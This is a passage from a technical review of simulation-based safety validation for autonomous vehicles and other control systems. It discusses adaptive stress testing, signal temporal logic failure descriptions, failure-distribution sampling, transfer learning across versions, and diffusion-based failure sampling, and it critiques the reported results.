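Even a varied list of crashes that are the vehicle's fault can be hard to interpret. A crosswalk run of 50 steps with six disturbances per step contains 300 numbers, and most have no bearing on the crash. NASA's package, described earlier, looks for patterns in failures after the search has found them. In *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) search for the pattern directly. Their algorithm returns a short statement about the disturbances, chosen so that runs that satisfy it tend to end in a likely crash.

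They write the statements in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for describing signals over time. STL has "and", "or" and "not", comparisons such as $x < 10$, and two operators for time. $\Box_{[t_1,t_2]}$ means "always between $t_1$ and $t_2$", and $\Diamond_{[t_1,t_2]}$ means "at some point between $t_1$ and $t_2$". Engineers can translate an STL formula into English almost word for word.

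The search uses *genetic programming*, which improves a population of formulas by selection. It begins with 1,000 random ones. For each formula $\varphi$, the algorithm draws $N$ disturbance sequences $\mathbf{x}_i$ that satisfy it, simulates them, and computes

$$\text{score}(\varphi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{\mathbf{x}_i \in E\}$$

where the last factor is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. A formula does well if its runs usually crash and the crashes are probable. The algorithm then keeps some of the better formulas, makes others by swapping parts between two of them, and alters others by replacing a part with something random. It does this for 30 generations.

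To draw sequences that satisfy a formula, Corso and Kochenderfer convert the formula into limits on the disturbances at particular times. Drawing sequences at random and discarding those that don't fit would be simpler, but almost none would fit a demanding formula. For "A or B", the algorithm picks one side at random, enforces it, and leaves the other free. It then draws all the disturbances from the ordinary probability model within those limits, so disturbances that aren't in the formula keep their usual distribution.

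Their first test was a left turn across oncoming traffic. The car under test is 15 m from the centre of the intersection, travelling at 9 m/s, and an oncoming car is 29 m away, travelling at 10 m/s. Normally the turning car gets through first. At each 0.18-second step, the oncoming car can carry on as normal, speed up or slow down by a medium or a major amount, toggle its turn signal, or change whether it will turn. Carrying on has probability 0.976, each medium speed change 0.01, and each other action 0.001.

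The best formula was $\Box_{[0,0.36]}\,a_{\text{maj}}$, a description an engineer can act on directly. It means that the oncoming car has a major acceleration, 3 m/s², throughout the first 0.36 seconds. This adds only about 1.1 m/s to the car's speed, just enough for it to reach the turning car at the end of the turn, because the driving policy had judged the gap by the oncoming car's initial speed and hadn't allowed for any such change.

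In a second left-turn case, the oncoming car signals a turn at the first step and then drives straight on, and 99.4% of the runs that fit this description crash. (The baseline figure printed for this case is greater than 1, so there is nothing to compare it with.) The third starts the oncoming car farther away, at 29 m/s. Corso and Kochenderfer also tried the familiar crosswalk, once with moderate and once with heavy sensor noise. Their baseline was *importance sampling*, which samples rare disturbances more often than they naturally occur:

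| Case | Description found | Crash rate with the description | Crash rate with importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First left turn | Major acceleration throughout the first 0.36 s | 96.8% | 0.8% |
| Third left turn | Turn signal or major slowdown throughout the first 0.36 s | 16.4% | 0.18% |
| Crosswalk, moderate noise | Pedestrian's acceleration stays at two fixed, tiny values | 100% | 13% |
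| Crosswalk, heavy noise | Fixed accelerations plus a fixed error in the measured speed | 100% | 8% |

These rates apply only when the description is true. Under the model's probabilities, two major accelerations in a row happen once in a million runs. The rates also don't count the simulations used to find the description. That search took 30 generations of 1,000 formulas, with several simulations per formula, whereas importance sampling needs no search. The baseline wasn't AST, which also searches for likely failures, so the test doesn't show that the descriptions lead to likelier crashes than AST would have found.

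Corso and Kochenderfer also report that their crashes were more probable than the baseline's. In the first left turn, the average probability of a disturbance was 0.78 in their crashes and 0.11 in the baseline's. But the baseline chose uniformly among seven disturbances whose probabilities add up to 1, which gives an average of one seventh, or about 0.14. Most of the gap therefore comes from the choice of baseline, and a better-designed sampler would have been a harder test.

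The description of the third left turn is weaker than the others. Five out of six runs that fit it end safely, so it is a warning sign rather than an explanation of the crash. The crosswalk descriptions, by contrast, are too specific. In the moderate-noise case, the formula fixes the pedestrian's acceleration at 0.019 m/s² along the road and −0.026 m/s² across it for the whole run. This leaves the sensor noise free but allows only one path for the pedestrian, which is about as specific as the single crash that AST returns. The scoring rule encourages such narrow formulas. Because an average can't exceed its largest term, a formula that only the most likely crash satisfies will score at least as well as any broader one. Corso and Kochenderfer list better coverage of the disturbances as future work.

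That formula is still informative, perhaps more than they suggest. Such small accelerations change the pedestrian's speed by less than 0.1 m/s over the three seconds before the crash. The car hits someone walking across the road at a nearly steady pace, so its driving policy fails in close to ordinary conditions.

### Dilemmas as the target

AST can search for events other than crashes because the tester defines the failure set. Reuel, Koren and colleagues (2022), with Corso as third of four authors, propose in *Using Adaptive Stress Testing to Identify Paths to Ethical Dilemmas in Autonomous Systems* to search for situations where the system has no ethical option left. They presented the work on 1 March 2022 at SafeAI, a workshop at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, and dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2022* (2022) lists it in the proceedings.

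Their slides, *Using AST to Identify Paths to Ethical Dilemmas*, define a dilemma in terms of ethical rules written by the tester, such as "don't harm humans". An action is unethical if it violates any of the rules, and the system is in a dilemma if every action available to it is unethical. The dilemma replaces the crash as the failure event, and AST searches for the most likely path to it. Reuel and her coauthors want to find out how a system gets into a dilemma so that designers can prevent it, whereas much of the debate about driverless cars concerns what the car should do once it is in one.

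Searching for dilemmas is a good way to handle the unavoidable crashes that troubled Corso and Du. A crash that no driver could avoid in the last second may have been easy to avoid ten seconds earlier, for example by slowing down near a school. The RSS reward filters out such crashes, whereas a search for dilemmas would return the path that led to them.

The slides present only an idea for a toy simulator, with no results. They list three obstacles: few simulators exist for ethical decisions, the rules have to be well defined for each context, and the definition ignores the later effects of a decision.

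The definition has other problems. A collision check looks only at what happened, but to recognise a dilemma the simulator has to work out the result of every available action, and a car that can steer and brake by any amount has infinitely many. The definition also treats all rules equally. If they include both "don't harm humans" and "don't cross a solid line", a car that has to cross the line to spare a pedestrian is in a dilemma, even though it clearly should cross. A longer list of rules produces more of these false dilemmas. Ranking the rules would help, but people would have to agree on the ranking. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) starts from the premise that there are no universal moral principles and that preferences differ between people and countries. It proposes *metamorphic testing*, which checks whether a car's behaviour changes as it should between related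 scenarios, so the tester doesn't need a single right answer for each one.

### Letting people mark the danger

Du later returned to the search for culpable crashes, without Corso. Standard AST needs a probability for every disturbance, which can be impossible to supply in heavy traffic. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) tested a driving policy on a simulated three-lane highway, where the solver controlled the eight nearest vehicles. Each could change lanes to the left or right, accelerate, brake or do nothing, which gives 390,625 combinations at every step. Drivers also react to one another, so their choices aren't independent.

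Du and Driggs-Campbell replaced probability with human judgement. People labelled moments from simulated runs as dangerous or safe, and a neural network learned to predict the labels along with its own uncertainty. During the search, the solver earns

$$(1-\sigma^2)\,\beta\mu + \sigma^2 h(s)$$

at each step, where $\mu$ is the average predicted danger, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the predictions, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. When the network is unsure, more of the reward comes from $h$, a simple measure based on the distance to the car ahead.

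They compared this with a search that used $h$ alone, and scored the crashes by RSS. The median share of time steps with an improper response rose from 21% to 32% in one of two starting configurations, and the share also rose in the other. This evidence is better than the 2019 evidence in one respect, because RSS was used only for scoring and the solver was never rewarded for violating it. They also tried a version without human labels, which treated a moment as critical if the driving policy's own estimates put its best action far above the average one. This version barely improved on $h$ alone. When a collision is already certain, the policy's estimates are equally bad for every action, so this measure misses some of the most dangerous moments. With either measure of danger, the reward contains no probabilities, so the tester can't identify which of the resulting crashes is the most likely.

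## Estimating the whole range of failures and reusing past tests

The probability of the most likely failure does not measure a system's overall risk. Koren and colleagues give two reasons to look for that failure in their general formulation of AST. It exposes a weakness that engineers can fix, and because no other failure is more probable, it "provides a bound on the likelihood of failures".

The bound holds for each single trajectory, as long as the solver has found the true optimum, but not for the total risk. Suppose one car has a single way to crash, with probability 0.0001, and another has 1,000 ways, each with probability 0.00005. The first car crashes in 0.01% of runs and the second in 5%, but comparing only their most likely failures makes the second look twice as safe.

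The probability of the most likely crash multiplied by the number of possible crashes is an upper bound on the total probability of a crash, but it is usually too high to be useful. Corso's left-turn tests allow seven disturbances at each step, so a run of only ten steps has about 282 million possible sequences. The probability of any one crash is a lower bound on the total. If the disturbances are continuous, that lower bound is zero, because any exact sequence of accelerations has probability zero, and the solver compares probability densities instead.

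### The failure distribution

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, try to estimate the whole *failure distribution*. For a trajectory $\tau$ that ends in state $s_N$, it is

$$f(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{1}\{s_N \in E\}\,p(\tau)}{P(\text{failure})}$$

The failure distribution $f$ leaves out the safe runs and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. In the earlier example of three short runs, two ended in crashes, with probabilities 0.001 and 0.0081. If no other crashes were possible, $f$ would give them probabilities of 11% and 89%. AST returns only the second crash, whereas a sampler that follows $f$ returns both in these proportions.

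There are too many trajectories to list, so Corso and colleagues work with states. They define $v(s)$ as the probability that a run now in state $s$ will end in failure:

$$v(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a failure} \\ 0 & \text{if the run has ended safely} \\ \sum_x p(x \mid s)\,v(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the state that disturbance $x$ leads to. *Dynamic programming* solves this kind of equation by working backward from the final states, which suits rare failures because the calculation starts from the crash. Once $v$ is known, the policy for choosing disturbances is

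$$\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\,v(s')}{v(s)}$$

It favours a disturbance that is common, or that leads somewhere dangerous, or both. Say the car ahead either drives normally, with probability 0.99, or brakes suddenly, with probability 0.01. After normal driving the probability of a crash is 0.001, and after sudden braking it is 0.5. Then

$$v(s) = 0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.00599$$

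and the policy chooses braking with probability $0.005/0.00599$, or about 83%. It still chooses normal driving 17% of the time, because about 17% of the crashes from this state begin that way.

The proof that this policy samples the failure distribution is short. Write $p_t$ for the natural probability of the disturbance at step $t$, and $v_t$ for the probability of failure after that step, with $v_0$ for the start. The probability that the policy produces a given run is the product of its choices, which for three steps is

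$$\frac{p_1 v_1}{v_0} \cdot \frac{p_2 v_2}{v_1} \cdot \frac{p_3 v_3}{v_2} = \frac{v_3}{v_0}\; p_1 p_2 p_3$$

Every intermediate $v$ appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel and only the first and last remain, however long the run is. If the run ends safely, the last $v$ is 0, so the policy never produces that run. If it ends in a crash, the last $v$ is 1, and the result is $f(\tau)$, the run's natural probability divided by the total probability of failure.

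The proof assumes that the disturbances are the only source of chance and that the system is Markov, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current state. The car in the toolbox's tutorial smooths its measurements with a filter, so its next move depends on earlier readings. The system is therefore Markov only if the state includes the filter's memory, which may not be accessible in a black-box system.

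### Splitting traffic into pairs

Corso and colleagues tested the method on a car turning left from a side road at a T-junction, with other cars on the main road. The disturbances were the same seven used in the left-turn tests with logic formulas. To make the calculation finite, they limited each car to 15 possible positions and 15 possible speeds. With two lanes and a turn signal that is on or off, each car has 900 states. Two cars have 810,000 joint states, which a computer can handle, but five cars have about 590 trillion.

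They therefore split the five-car scene into four pairs, each made up of the car under test and one other car, and solved each pair separately. To recombine the answers, they used *attend, adapt and transfer* (A2T), a neural network design that Rajendran and colleagues had introduced in 2017:

$$\tilde v(s) = w_0(s)\,v_{\text{base}}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i(s)\,v_i(s^{(i)})$$

Each $v_i$ is the solution for one pair, and $s^{(i)}$ is the part of the state that describes that pair. The base network, $v_{\text{base}}$, learns from the full scene and can fill in what the pairs leave out, such as one car blocking another. A second network sets the weights, which depend on the state and sum to 1. Both networks learn from runs of the full simulator, with disturbances chosen using the current estimate of $v$. As the estimate improves, more runs end in crashes, which gives the networks more crashes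 to learn from.

A weighted average of individual risks can understate the total risk. If four cars each pose an independent 1% risk, the total is nearly 4%, but no average of the four can exceed 1%, so the base network has to make up the difference. This matters more for estimating risk than for finding crashes, because the policy depends only on the relative values of $v$.

The baselines were Monte Carlo sampling, which draws disturbances at their natural rates, importance sampling with all disturbances equally likely, and the cross-entropy method:

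| Method | Crash rate, two cars | Crash rate, five cars | Average log probability of a disturbance in a crash, two cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.008 | 0.0011 | −0.31 |
| Uniform importance sampling | 0.050 | 0.033 | −5.29 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.009 | 0.0027 | −0.45 |
| Dynamic programming (with A2T for five cars) | 0.167 | 0.222 | −0.66 |

Corso and colleagues report a gain of one to two orders of magnitude over the importance sampling baselines. That is right for the cross-entropy method (19 and 82 times) and also for Monte Carlo (about 21 and 200 times). The gain over uniform importance sampling is only about 3 and 7 times, but uniform sampling finds crashes that would practically never happen. Over ten steps, the gap in the last column makes a typical crash from dynamic programming about $10^{20}$ times as probable as one from uniform sampling.

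The table also shows that the estimates of $v$ are rough. With an exact $v$, every run that began from a state where a crash was possible would crash, but the actual crash rates are 17% and 22%. The Monte Carlo crashes are true samples from the failure distribution, so crashes from an exact method should resemble them, but those from dynamic programming are less probable. The range of starting positions may explain some of this difference, since the policy steers toward a crash even from starts where crashes are very rare.

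The crash rates don't account for the simulator steps needed to compute $v$. Covering every joint state and disturbance for two cars takes about 5.7 million steps. Monte Carlo sampling would find more than 2,000 crashes with that many steps, in runs of 20 steps each. The method is therefore more attractive when crashes are much rarer than 8 in 1,000, or when the tester wants to reuse $v$ for many starting positions.

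AST wasn't among the baselines, so the experiment doesn't show how many kinds of failure it would miss. In the five-car scene, Corso and colleagues also disturbed only one car per step, which cut the choices at each step from 2,401 to 28. Two drivers could still misbehave a fifth of a second apart, but they couldn't both accelerate hard over the same few steps. In the sample crash they print, only one driver misbehaves, by signaling a turn and then going straight.

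### Testing the next version

Developers revise a driving policy many times, and each revision needs a new test. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020; presented at AAAI 2021) reuses A2T to apply knowledge from earlier tests. The components are now solutions for earlier versions of the system rather than for pairs of cars. The goal is again to find the most likely failure, so the network estimates the value of each disturbance, $Q(s,x)$, which is the total reward the solver can expect after choosing it.

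They distinguish two situations. A *learning system* improves from version to version, so old failures disappear or become harder to trigger, but much of an old solution still applies. *Comparable systems* are about equally good but behave differently, so a sequence of disturbances that makes one fail may not affect another. For example, a car with a blind spot on its left and a car with one on its right fail in mirror-image ways, so a solution for the first must be flipped before it works on the second.

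Corso and Kochenderfer let the network learn the flip. They added a linear transformation of the state, $A_i$, before each old solution $Q_i$, and another of the disturbance values, $B_i$, after it:

$$Q_i^{\text{adapted}}(s) = B_i\,Q_i(A_i s)$$

A2T then averages the adapted solutions with one learned from scratch, using weights that depend on the state, as before. Both transformations initially change almost nothing, and training adjusts them.

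Corso and Kochenderfer ran one set of tests in a *gridworld*, a board on which the system tries to reach a reward square while an adversary tries to collide with it. For the learning system, they saved ten versions of an agent as it trained. For comparable systems, they moved the walls and rewards. The other tests used a car with a blind spot at a crosswalk. For the learning system, the blind spot shrank from 30° to 6° over ten versions. For comparable systems, they used nine cars with blind spots in different directions, picked from 30 candidates to make transfer difficult.

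| Tests | Effect on training steps needed to match a search from scratch |
|---|---|
| Gridworld, learning system | Basic A2T cut them by up to half |
| Gridworld, comparable systems | Basic A2T needed more steps; with transformations, up to half as many |
| Driving, learning system | Both forms of A2T cut them more than tenfold in some cases |

In the driving tests with comparable systems, the transformations also beat basic A2T on many tasks. However, the tenfold saving comes from an easy case. The blind spot shrank without changing direction, so each new blind spot lay inside the old one and the new version had no new faults, whereas real revisions often introduce some.

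Fine-tuning, which trains the previous network further, did worse than a search from scratch in three of the four sets of tests. But Corso and Kochenderfer retrained only the last layer, which is a weak form of fine-tuning. Koren's tests with crude and detailed simulators, described earlier, show that starting from a trained network can save a great deal of work, although it sometimes failed there too.

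All these savings leave out the training on earlier versions. That is reasonable for a developer who has to test every version anyway and so already has the old solutions. The first version still takes the full number of steps, so if each of nine later versions takes half as many, the saving over all ten is 45%. A team with no earlier tests, or one that has changed its sensors so that the old states no longer match, would have to do the earlier training too.

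The experiment also differs from how a team would use the method. Corso and Kochenderfer trained every old solution from scratch. In practice, the solution for version five would be an A2T network built on versions one to four, and they did not test whether the savings continue when networks are stacked this way. They suggest compressing each network before reusing it. They also did not establish which failures the networks found. Average reward went up, but a solver that relies on old solutions could earn a high average reward and still miss a fault introduced by the latest revision.

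### Sampling failures in larger systems

Corso's thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021), covers tests at both the crosswalk and the T-junction. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) wrote that dynamic programming doesn't scale to larger state spaces. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, they replaced it with neural networks that learn from simulated runs. They wanted to estimate the probability of failure as well as find examples. With Monte Carlo sampling, estimating a probability $\mu$ to within a relative error $\epsilon$ takes about $1/(\mu\epsilon^2)$ runs. If a failure happens once in a billion runs, estimating its probability to within 10% takes about 100 billion runs.

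Importance sampling needs fewer runs, but it has to correct for making failures more common. It weights each failure by its natural probability divided by the probability with which the sampler produced it. In the braking example, the policy brakes 83% of the time instead of 1%, so that step multiplies the weight by 0.012. If $v$ were exact, every crash from a given start would have a weight equal to the probability of failure, so a single run would give that probability.

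A learned policy only approximates this. Corso, Kim and colleagues train it to resemble the failure distribution. They first count the most dangerous fraction of runs as failures, then raise the standard until only real failures count. They train several policies at once because one policy may cover only one kind of failure. On an *inverted pendulum*, a rod that a controller has to keep upright, they used fewer samples than Monte Carlo and got more accurate estimates, while AST concentrated on a single kind of failure.

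Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, dropped the Markov assumption by working with whole runs. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples by following gradients. Here the gradient measures how a small change in each disturbance affects how close the run comes to failure. In one test, a lunar lander estimates its position from noisy readings. In the most likely failure, the altimeter first reads slightly low and then too high, and the lander fails to increase its thrust at the critical moment.

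Failures made up 98% of the samples for a pendulum, 78% for the crosswalk and 16% for the lander, compared with 0.3%, 0.05% and 0.003% under Monte Carlo sampling. The method only works if a computer can differentiate the simulator and the system under test, which rules out compiled software like the ACAS X prototypes.

The samples also don't seem to follow the failure distribution in the pendulum test. Delecki and colleagues ran ten separate chains of samples to reach different kinds of failure, but each chain contributes 1,000 samples no matter how rare its kind of failure is. Falls in one direction had an average log-likelihood of −17.4, and falls in the other averaged −28.1. The overall average was −24.7, so about two thirds of the samples must have been the less likely kind. The failures found by Monte Carlo, which are true samples from the failure distribution, averaged −18.4.

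The next method works on black boxes again. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), which Delecki led and Corso coauthored, uses a *diffusion model*, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples, as image generators do. The method, DiFS, generates sequences of disturbances, simulates them, keeps those that came closest to failure, retrains the model on them and repeats. This time AST was a baseline. To know what the true failures looked like, Delecki and his coauthors collected 1,000 per system by Monte Carlo sampling, which for the lander took two billion runs and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. *Coverage* is the share of these true failures that have a generated sample close by:

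| System | Method | Samples that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar lander | AST | 91% | 3% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | DiFS | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | AST | 41% | 0.2% |

A method that looks for one failure can be expected to have low coverage, and these figures show how much of the range it misses. AST's 41% on the F-16 is an average over five training runs whose results varied very widely. Probably two of the runs found failures almost every time and the other three found none.

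Stanford researchers have continued this work without Corso. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports crash rates of up to 21% from generated sensor noise, and finds that the cross-entropy method produces too many crashes of a rare kind and too few of some common kinds.

### A test on a commercial truck

Almost all of these experiments used simple driving policies. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) worked with the company Torc Robotics to apply AST and DiFS to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck, and the solver controls the error in the car's measured position. Monte Carlo sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs with the truck's software, while the Intelligent Driver Model, the simple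 policy in most of Corso's tests, crashed in 40% of runs.

After 1,000 training runs each, AST caused a collision in 94.6% of its test runs and DiFS in 3.1%. DiFS had done far better on the lander and the F-16, but there it had 100,000 simulations to learn from. Warner and colleagues judged four of DiFS's nine collisions with the truck to be physically unavoidable and blamed the planner for the other five.

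Warner and colleagues found AST's collisions less varied than those from DiFS, with three distinct patterns of position error among 300 AST collisions. They were also much less probable, with an average log probability per run of −2,870 for AST and −1,491 for DiFS. AST is supposed to find the most likely failure, but here it found far less likely ones than DiFS did. A tester who used its result as an upper bound on failure probability would have been wrong even about single trajectories.

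Corso also coauthored a textbook on these methods, *Algorithms for Validation* (2026), with Kochenderfer, Katz and Moss. It covers falsification, failure probability estimation, formal methods for working out every state a system can reach, and ways to explain failures and monitor systems in use. MIT Press scheduled the 442-page book for November 2026. A free PDF was already available in July 2025, when a Stanford doctoral student gave a JuliaCon talk, *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), applying the book's methods to two aircraft on a collision course.
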